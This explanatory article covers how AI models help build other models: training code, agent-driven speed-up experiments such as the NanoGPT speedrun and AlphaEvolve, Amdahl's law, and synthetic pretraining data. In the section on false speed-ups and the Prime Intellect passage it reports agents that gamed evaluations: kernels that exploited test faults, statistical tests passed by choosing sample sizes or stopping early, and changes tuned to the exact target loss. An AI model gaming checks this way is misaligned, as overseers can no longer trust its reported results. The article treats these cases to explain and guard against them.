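# How language models help build other models: training code, pipelines, synthetic data and the time saved

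## The work of building a model, and which parts of it models now do

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To build one, a team collects a very large body of text and writes software that adjusts the network until it predicts that text well. The team runs this software for weeks on hundreds of processors, then trains the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Until about 2023, people did nearly all of this work themselves. Existing language models now write much of the code, produce a growing share of the training data, grade answers and run some of the experiments.

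*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It splits the human work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and divide up the computing time. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, hunt for bugs and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, models seemed most useful for engineering, above all coding.

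The leading companies publish little about how they build their models, so most of the detail below comes from two research institutes that publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, does the same for six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

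### From raw text to a finished model

The raw data is mostly web pages, with code, mathematics and academic papers added. People choose the sources, write the programs that remove duplicates and junk, and decide on the proportions. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of about 6 trillion. Trying several mixes at full size is too expensive, so teams compare them by training small models. The K2 Team also used small runs to predict how each mix would score at full size, and chose a mix with more web text as a result.

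Language models already write some of the training data. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or labelled in place of a person, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. The model that produces the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, including step-by-step reasoning for 250 million maths problems.

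The training code reads this data, measures how badly the network predicts it (the loss), adjusts the parameters and regularly saves a copy, or checkpoint. Much of the code handles splitting this work across GPUs, the processors that do the calculations. A model of 375 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU, so each holds a slice and they constantly exchange results. Bugs in this code can be hard to notice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes late-night debugging of the code that feeds in the data, and a subtle bug in how the model was split, as things that polished papers leave out.

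A team has to choose the settings for the main training run before it starts. The K2 Team had planned to train its largest model with a batch (the text processed between parameter updates) of 67 million tokens. It tested a scaled-down version of that batch against one half the size on small models of three widths, trying nine learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters) for every combination. The smaller batch lowered the training loss at all three widths, by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text outside the training set, the improvement shrank to 1.1% and 0.4% at two widths, and the smaller batch did very slightly worse at the third. The team halved the batch anyway. An agent can plausibly take over the routine work of launching such a grid of runs, but it is harder to hand off the decision that mixed results from tiny models are good enough for a run of 15 trillion tokens.

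The next step is pretraining, the long run in which the network learns to predict the whole corpus. People spend this stage waiting for computers, but they still have to supervise the run. For the largest K2 model, a monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted at step 199,500, and in five of the six attempts that got far enough, the loss spiked at nearly the same place. The run got past that point only after it went back to step 196,000. A little later it restarted more than forty times from another checkpoint before going back further fixed the problem. The team deliberately let the monitor repeat restarts like this, because an engineer who sees repeated failures at one step knows to look at the checkpoint and decide how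 far back to go.

That monitor compares numbers with fixed thresholds and contains no language model. Plenty of automation in this field is this older kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think language models could help watch and repair large runs, but found little data on how well they do it.

Both teams followed pretraining with a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text, and increased the length of text the model can handle at once. The result is a base model, such as Olmo 3 Base, which has learned only to predict text. If asked a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical use. The boundary between this training and the next stage has become less clear, though. The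 K2 Team, for example, mixes instructions and records of agents at work into its data well before the next stage.

Post-training covers everything after the base model, and mostly uses two methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on examples of the desired answers. The K2 Team used it to teach its largest model the message formats of agent software that the model had handled badly.
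- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts, scores them, and makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model searches the web for an answer, and training strengthens whatever it did when the answer was right.

The score in RL often comes from a verifier, a program that checks an answer mechanically, for example by running a test suite on code the model wrote. A model can raise its score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests, which is called reward hacking. It is as much a problem in agents that build models as in the models they build.

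The recipes differ a lot. The Olmo team ran SFT, then preference tuning (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer), then RL. The K2 Team began with RL on its largest model, then trained five specialists in areas such as search and tool use and averaged them into one model in a few minutes. It then looked at what the merged model still did badly, and finished with SFT. People choose the tasks, build the environments the model practises in, and pick the settings. Models also help build the environments. One company employee told Toner and colleagues' workshop that he was generating around a thousand RL environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made alone.

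Engineers evaluate the model throughout the work. They run each checkpoint on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, and use the scores to choose between checkpoints and find faults. The scores mislead if the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. They can also be hard to interpret for more ordinary reasons. During one stage, the K2 model with 3.7 billion parameters lost about 28 points on a broad knowledge test, with no matching jump in its loss, and had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Someone who saw only the low score would have had to decide whether to stop the run.

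When no mechanical check exists, developers use a judge model, which is a language model that grades or audits another model's output. For example, a judge might read two essays and pick the better one. Toner and colleagues report that developers use judge models at massive scale to filter training data, support safety training and grade solutions.

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days of elapsed time on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs.

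| Stage | Elapsed time | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 44.5 days | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 on 1,024, crashes included |
| Midtraining | about 1.5 days | two parallel runs, merging, evaluation |
| Extension to longer texts | about 1 day | one run, merging, evaluation |
| SFT | about 2 days | 36 hours of training at four learning rates in parallel, then about 12 hours of evaluation and merging |
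| Preference tuning | several days | about 18 hours of training, stretched by unstable machines |
| RL | about 5 days | the final runs, with at least a day lost to instability |

During pretraining, the team waits for one long training run to finish. The theory of post-training is less developed, so the team has to find good settings by trial, waiting for a series of short runs and making a decision after each.

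### From copied snippets to delegated work

Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own working practice changed. From 2021 to 2023, while the company built the first Claude, its staff wrote code on laptops, as at any other technology company. From 2023 they also asked chatbots for short snippets and copied them into their text editors. With this method, a person has to paste in the code, run it, read the error message, paste that back into the chat and try again.

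In 2025 software took over that loop. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read files, write and run code, and see the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, is a scaffold, and Claude acts as an agent when it works inside it, for example by editing a training script until the tests pass. At first such agents wrote and edited code, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, they ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic says Claude was already running code in 2025, so the periods overlap more than the company's timeline suggests.

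In one of the article's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

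The engineer here supplied a goal but no method. Anthropic presents this as the general pattern in its engineering work, with people still clearly better at choosing the goals. Anthropic is describing its own product and picked the example, but the heavy use of models seems real. Toner and colleagues, writing about the situation a year earlier, say that private conversations confirmed it was more than marketing. They quote a successful researcher who said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

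### Amdahl's law

Suppose an agent does make some tasks much faster. How much faster does the whole project go? The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the standard answer in 1967, for programs that run on many processors at once. Speed-up here means the time without the improvement divided by the time with it, so 2× means half the time. If a share p of the total time benefits, and that share goes s times faster, the overall speed-up S is

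S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the original time that doesn't change, and p/s is what the accelerated share shrinks to. If a 100-day project includes 30 days of writing code, and an agent makes the coding five times faster, then p = 0.3 and s = 5. The 30 days become 6 and the other 70 stay, so the project takes 76 days and the speedup S is 1/0.76, or about 1.32. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need 70 days, and S would be about 1.43. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps far more. With p = 0.9 and the same fivefold gain, S is about 3.6.

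*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents take the place of the processors, routine subtasks are the work they can share, and the work that needs new human thought limits the speedup. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint from computing, in which extra capacity can be used to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner.

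The formula assumes the untouched part stays the same size, but in practice it may grow. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its engineers produced more code. If extra review added five days to the project in the example, it would take 81 days and the speed-up would fall to about 1.23.

To estimate when a model will be ready, p has to be a share of elapsed time, which can be very different from a share of working hours. An assistant that halves the hours engineers spend on coding would not shorten Olmo 3's 44 days of pretraining unless the code it wrote also ran faster.

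### Four questions that people often confuse

Claims about AI-assisted development refer to at least four different measures: how much the model wrote, how much more the team produced, how much less time a task took, and how much sooner the new model was finished. A large number for one implies very little about the others.

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. This figure doesn't measure time saved. If typing code was a small part of an engineer's day, a model could write nearly all of it and save little time.

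Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, which is Gustafson's case of doing more work in the same time. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic did not save four years, because it had not planned to have a person do this work.

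Task time is the working time that one task takes. For the crashed training jobs, the comparison was two hours against two to three days. The second number in such a comparison is the weaker one because it is somebody's estimate. Program speed is also easy to confuse with task time. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, made a small piece of training code run about 52 times as fast as the starting version. This figure measures the program's speed, and the company warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

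Calendar time is the time from the start of a model project to the finished model. Anthropic's article gives no figure for it. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks the automation of AI research well and sensibly propose following several together, but even the most open accounts rarely report calendar time. The 56 days for Olmo 3 start when training starts, so they exclude the team's earlier work developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The K2 Team reports 13.3 days of post-training for its largest model, excluding the gaps between stages when people were preparing data, running small experiments or waiting for machines.

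## Writing training code and making it run faster

Better training code can shorten even pretraining, when people mostly wait for the run to finish. Engineers can speed up a training run in two ways. They can make each step (one update of the parameters) faster, for example by rewriting the code that multiplies matrices. They can also reduce the number of steps the network needs to reach the same loss, for example by changing how the learning rate falls over the run.

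A faster matrix multiplication should produce the same numbers as the old one, apart from rounding, so a program can check it in seconds. A new learning-rate schedule changes every number in the run, so to check it someone has to train a model, usually several times, and compare the losses.

Agents suit both kinds of work, because every attempt ends in a number and, on a small model, takes only minutes.

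### The procedure

The engineer first sets a goal and times the existing code. The goal has to cover what must stay the same as well as what should improve. Without a fixed performance target, an agent could cut the training time simply by training the model less. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in May 2024, is a good example of such a goal. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as they can. The hardware and the target loss never change, but contestants may rewrite almost everything else.

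The baseline time has to come from the same machine that times the new versions. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, re-ran a speedrun record with an official time of 85.56 seconds and got a slightly slower result, which is usual for this code because of noise and hardware differences. If the agent's machine were 2% faster than the one behind the official time, a new version would appear 2% faster even if the agent's changes had no effect.

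Correctness tests come next, to catch code that is fast because it is wrong. For a matrix multiplication, the test compares the output with that of the original code on many inputs. For a whole training script, the test measures the loss on held-out text. The agent must not be able to edit these tests. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a strict version in which an agent that claimed a record had to train its model eight times, from random seeds it could not change. A frozen checking program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a threshold that leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. The company added such rules because agents in earlier runs had passed the statistical test by exploiting their freedom to choose the sample size, and had stopped runs too early.

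The third step is profiling, or measuring how long each part of the program takes, to avoid spending days on parts that hardly affect its speed. In METR's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the step times in its own training logs to find that data loading was slowing the run, then rewrote the loader for a gain of about 0.4%. Examining the code carefully can also reveal mistakes. In a separate analysis from April, METR (2026) describes how Station, an agent system from Dualverse AI, found that the compiled speedrun code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

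The agent starts editing only at this point. It makes a change, runs the tests, times the result, and keeps or drops the change. Working in small steps keeps a good edit from hiding a bad one, but a single trial can still lead to the wrong conclusion. In Prime Intellect's experiments, xAI's Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own implementation. The stronger models retried ideas that had failed earlier, and after each improvement they checked whether the older changes still helped. When a newer change made two of the mechanisms behind its previous record useless, Kimi K3 deleted them.

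The last step is to confirm the gain on a longer run, preferably with a larger model. A trial of a few minutes won't reveal a slow memory leak that crashes the job after a day, or a training schedule that only suits short runs. A fresh run also removes some of the luck that helped the winning version score best.

### Anthropic's repeated test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×, but gives no figure for what a person could reach in a week.

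The higher a speedup already is, the less time a further increase saves. If the original code takes 100 minutes, it takes about 33 minutes at 3×, 25 at 4× and a little under 2 at 52×. Data Science Dojo, a training company, gives a later figure of 69.61× for Claude Mythos 5 in its summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. That would bring the time down to about 1.4 minutes, only about half a minute less than at 52×. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a later and smaller model, did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, so its score on this one was lower.

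The multiple does not show how much faster real training would run because, as Anthropic points out, it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person on the same task. That seems right, because code that nobody has tuned may waste most of its running time, and an agent that removes the waste will produce a huge multiple, while a company's real training code has already been tuned for years. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test also runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, so it leaves out the problem of keeping thousands of GPUs busy while they exchange results.

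The test shows that models have become much better at repeatedly editing code and timing it, and that they now do better than a good engineer does in a first day on the task. It doesn't show how much they can improve code that experts have already tuned.

### AlphaEvolve, and why 23% became 1%

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that worked on code of this kind. A simple agent improves one program at a time. AlphaEvolve keeps a whole population of programs and breeds new ones from the best, in a loop that resembles natural selection. A person first supplies a description of the problem, a working program to start from, and an evaluator that scores any new version. The loop then runs as follows:

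1. The software picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google DeepMind used its faster model, Gemini Flash, to explore many ideas and its stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more insightful suggestions.
3. The software compiles each new program and passes it to the evaluator.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

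If the database held only close variants of the current best program, the search could get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system avoids this by using techniques such as separate "islands" of programs and by weighing variety in features like program length and complexity alongside the score. A slow program with an unusual design can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one. Because a program judges every candidate, the search can test very large numbers of them without a person reviewing each one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, so the search can only be as good as the score the user has written.

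Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the processor. The kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the gap. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, so it saves about 19%. If that shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have filled about 0.01/0.19 of the run, or roughly 5%. As a check, p = 0.053 and s = 1.23 in the formula give

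S = 1 / (0.947 + 0.053/1.23) ≈ 1.01

Google DeepMind didn't publish the kernel's share of training time, so the 5% is an inference. The estimate is a little over 4% if "23% faster" means 23% less time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened the run by only about 5%.

A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a run that occupies thousands of processors. Over the 44.5 days of Olmo 3's pretraining, it would come to nearly eleven hours. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much this shortened any complete training run, and the saving would again depend on the kernel's share of the total running time.

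The engineers' time fell more. Google DeepMind says kernel optimisation went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But people still have to write the evaluator, which can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent many months discovering hidden constraints that they had to state before it produced valid solutions. An evaluator is easier to write for a kernel, because the old version already defines the right answer.

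### Starting from code that people have already tuned

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test than speeding up untuned code. METR found that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speed-up of 31×. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, though none was a deep new idea, which was also true of most human records from the same period. METR could not tell how much the people had guided the agents, how much computing was used, or how many failed attempts came first.

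Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the competition's history into a controlled test. They made 19 tasks, each from a pair of consecutive records. The agent received the older record's training script and had to match the time of the newer one. In some versions it also received hints, which ranged from pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain language) to a short paper about the change. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

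fraction recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took 300 seconds, the new one took 200, and the agent's script took 250, the fraction is 0.5. An agent that makes the script slower scores below zero.

The researchers tested four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With the most useful hints, o3-mini recovered about 40% to 46%, which is low given that the hints described the change the agent had to make. DeepSeek-R1, however, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to build something complicated and produced buggy code. One record depended on FlexAttention, a new software library, and both models that received its documentation did slightly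 worse than they did without it.

Zhao and colleagues also gave o3-mini all the hints and had it build each version on its own previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. The agent's code could be fast enough to score well and still be a poor base for the next change. This matters in a codebase that a team improves for years.

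Prime Intellect's 2026 experiment used 18 newer models in 153 runs, some as long as eight days, without internet access. It used a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a tuned script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of that gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 only 8%. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences in their results to how carefully they ran experiments. Prime Intellect also cites a result from another company, Intology, whose agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days on similar hardware.

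METR used the original track, which measures training time, and started its agents from record 78, the result of almost two years of human improvements. It gave each of six models five days and up to $10,000 to cover GPU time and the cost of running the model. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, gains equal to one or two typical human contributions. Opus 4.8 did much better in Prime Intellect's experiment, where it cut the number of training steps by about 8%. The two tracks measure different things, but a large part of the difference is probably that people had already found more of the possible improvements on the original track.

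METR also used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to compare costs. It put the human cost of a 1% improvement at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was at least as cost-effective as a person up to a budget of about $3,300, and less cost-effective beyond that. METR acknowledges that these figures are uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the break-even budget drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the budget rises to $14,400. GPU time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs. A better set-up would be cheaper, but METR doubts that it would produce much larger gains.

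### Autoresearch, and whether gains survive on larger models

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a simpler arrangement called autoresearch, in which an agent works on nanochat, his code for training small chat models. The agent may edit only the file that contains the network and the training loop, not the one that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the instructions in a third file. Every trial trains for exactly five minutes, whereas the speedrun measures the time taken to reach a fixed loss. The agent keeps a change if the model predicts held-out text better at the end of the trial.

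Karpathy left the agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of the experiments produced no improvement. That ratio is tolerable when each experiment takes five minutes on one machine and nobody has to watch. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent once noticed a problem that the people who maintained the code had missed. A part of the network called the value embeddings had been training without regularisation, a mild restraint that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely.

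The agent had worked on a network with 12 layers. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent's 20 changes added up and also worked on a network with 24 layers. On the larger network, the time to reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

So the gains did hold at a larger scale, but Fortune rightly calls the second model "still fairly small". A two-hour run on one machine is far smaller than a run of weeks on a thousand GPUs. The speedrun's history is somewhat encouraging, because one of its early records introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters) that the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted. But a person invented Muon, and METR expects tricks that only help small models to fail at larger scale. Prime Intellect is also not strongly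 convinced that the methods its agents found would carry over. To find out, a team has to repeat the comparison at several increasing sizes and see whether the gain shrinks, which takes far more compute than the search that found it.

### How false speed-ups arise

An agent that tries hundreds of versions of a program is likely to find weaknesses in how its overseers measure them. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels. Some of the reported speed-ups turned out to come from exploiting faults in the evaluation.

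Such a fault can be simple. Suppose the test program runs the original kernel to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and compares the two results. If the right answer is still in the GPU's memory, a new kernel that does no work and returns whatever that memory contains will pass the test and appear extremely fast. The agent doesn't have to intend this, since a buggy kernel can read the wrong memory by accident. That kernel gets an excellent score, and the search then builds on it.

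Several cheap tests catch this:

- Run the new kernel before the original one, in a separate process, or fill the memory with meaningless values first. A kernel that only copies the old answer then fails.
- Use new random inputs of several sizes for each test, so that stored answers are useless.
- Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. GPUs work in the background, and a careless timer measures only how long it took to hand over the job.
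- Work out the shortest possible time, by dividing the number of calculations by the most the processor can do per second. A kernel that beats this limit is not doing all the calculations.
- Put the kernel back into the full training program and time that. If a kernel that filled 5% of the run appears to make the whole run 20% faster, something is wrong.

Other false gains come from noise. The time or loss of a run varies a little even if nobody changes the code, and the agent keeps the best result it sees. GPT-5.5 made about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If 650 useless variants were each timed once with a random error of 1%, the luckiest would look about 3% faster than the original. Averaging eight timings per variant would cut this false gain to about 1%. Timing the winner again removes it, because the new timing wasn't picked for being fast. METR re-ran every version that claimed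 progress at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared.

Some agents handle noise well without help. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it independently. Those runs tended to score near the top. In 42 runs the agent also noticed that chance differences between two versions are much smaller when both use the same random seed, which allows a much more precise comparison at the same cost.

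The hardest cases are changes that do make the measured run faster but are useless for anything else. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer whether he would accept the changes its two best agents had made. These are some of his verdicts:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share for the final stage on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
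| Opus 4.8 | Text window of the final stage cut from five blocks to three | about 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Keep training past the planned end and stop when the loss first touches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster data loading | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the largest weights once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

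The gains are calculated from scores recorded during the runs and add up to more than the re-timed totals. The rejected changes are tuned to an exact loss of 3.28, which has no special meaning outside the competition. METR treats them as a form of reward hacking, though the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were quite reasonable. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Re-timing cannot detect a change like this because it does speed up the test run. Testing it with a slightly different target or another model size would expose the problem, as would a reviewer who reads the code and asks why it should work anywhere else.

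## Generating text for pretraining

Besides speeding up the code, a team can reach a given loss sooner by changing the training text. Much of the new text now comes from language models, mainly because good web text is running short. A large run needs trillions of tokens, and a page helps less each time it is repeated. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, measured this effect in *BeyondWeb* (2025). A small model trained for two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks, while one trained on 20 billion tokens without repeats averaged 46.2%.

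### Three ways to produce the text

Suppose someone posts on a baking forum: "starter 3 wks in fridge, fed it 50g flour 50g water, doubled in 6 hrs". The table shows what a generator (the teacher model that writes the new text) might write when given this post and when given only a topic.

| Method | What the generator receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The post, and an instruction to rewrite it in clear, encyclopaedic English | "A sourdough starter can recover after three weeks in a refrigerator. One starter doubled in size six hours after a feed of 50 grams each of flour and water." |
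| Questions and answers | The post, and an instruction to turn it into questions with answers | "How long did the starter take to double after its feed? Six hours." |
| Textbook writing | The topic "fermentation" and a readership, such as school pupils | "Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and the gas makes dough rise. Exercise: why does dough rise more slowly in a cold room?" |

With the first two methods, the generator only has to reword facts from an existing page. When it writes a textbook, the facts come from its own training, including any mistakes it learned there, and it may repeat the same few explanations. Developers try to prevent this repetition by varying the topics and the intended readers.

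Generating textbooks takes more effort than summarizing web pages, but may not improve a model much more. Cosmopedia is a public dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a fairly large model wrote from a list of topics. In *BeyondWeb*'s tests, a model trained half on Cosmopedia and half on good web text scored 47.1%, compared with 46.7% when plain summaries of web pages replaced Cosmopedia. Much of the benefit of the textbooks therefore seems to come from putting more information into each token, which a summary also does.

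Rephrasing became popular after *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), but generators tend to shorten long pages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), pages rewritten as Wikipedia articles averaged 708 tokens, while the average page in that web collection has 1,243. To avoid shortening long texts, the Kimi Team cut them into pieces of about 256 tokens, had a model rewrite the pieces in order with the earlier text in view, and joined the results, as described in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). The team then compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original.

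The Kimi Team also tested whether rewriting text works better than repeating it. It trained an early checkpoint of its model on Wikipedia text in three ways. The model scored 23.76% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten passes over the raw text. It scored 27.39% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.94% after one pass over each of ten different versions. About 70% of the gain came from the first rewrite, and the rest came from using varied versions. For its actual training data, the team rephrased each large collection at most twice. It lists invented facts and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems in using the method more widely.

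### Choosing the prompt, the source and the generator

Developers can't tell from reading a sample whether a new kind of text will make a better model, so they have to generate several billion tokens of it, train a small model on them from scratch and test that model. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* For each recipe, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic text and half good web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The rows below all use the same one-billion-parameter generator and the same source pages.

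| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The good web text alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM alone, the best web collection in the comparison | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half continuations of web pages | 13.73 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Half varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
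| Half maths word problems with solutions | 15.31 |

Wikipedia-style rewriting adds 1.3 points compared with the pages the generator rewrote. It shows no benefit over the baseline Niklaus and colleagues use, DCLM, but that is a different set of pages. Scores vary by about 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs that differ only in random seed, so neighbouring rows may not differ, but the gap between the web text and the maths problems is far too large to be due to chance.

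A better reason to be careful with these scores is that benchmarks consist of questions, and so do most of the formats at the bottom of the table. Some of the improvement is probably practice at the form of the test. With a different generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points over DCLM, but on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 7.66 against DCLM's 9.25. *BeyondWeb* offers some evidence that familiarity with a style doesn't explain all of the improvement. Raising the share of natural conversation in ordinary web text from under 4% to 50% improved the average score by only 0.9 points.

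The quality of the source pages matters less than one might expect. In *BeyondWeb*, a mix of good web text and rewritten good pages scored 49.2%. With rewritten poor pages instead, the mix scored 48.6%, and with the poor pages left unrewritten, it scored 45.6%. Niklaus and colleagues likewise found that good web text mixed with tutorials made from poor pages (12.99) beat good web text alone (11.82). Tutorials made from poor pages and mixed with more poor pages scored only 9.63. A team with a limited supply of good human text should therefore put it into the mixture, and can have the generator rewrite worse pages. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) had already reported the largest benefits from turning low-quality and non-English text into questions and answers and mixing them with the originals.

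Teams filter text both before and after generation. Beforehand, a small classifier typically scores each source page for educational value, and teams discard the low-scoring pages. Checks on the generated text are often light, because nobody can examine a trillion tokens closely and most of the text has no single right answer to check against. Pretraining appears to tolerate many flaws in the data. SmolLM2, the generator that produced the best data for Niklaus and colleagues, completed the solution in only 68% of a sample of its maths problems.

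SmolLM2 generated better training text than Qwen 3, a model of the same size that followed the instructions perfectly. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to template collapse. Of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the word "Problem", whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. A model trained on the same opening millions of times learns little from it. This explanation is plausible but not settled. Across the generators, more rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29), and SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks may also explain its advantage. *BeyondWeb* supports the value of varied data with longer runs, of up to a trillion tokens. Data in a single format helped early and then stopped helping, while the benefit of varied formats kept growing.

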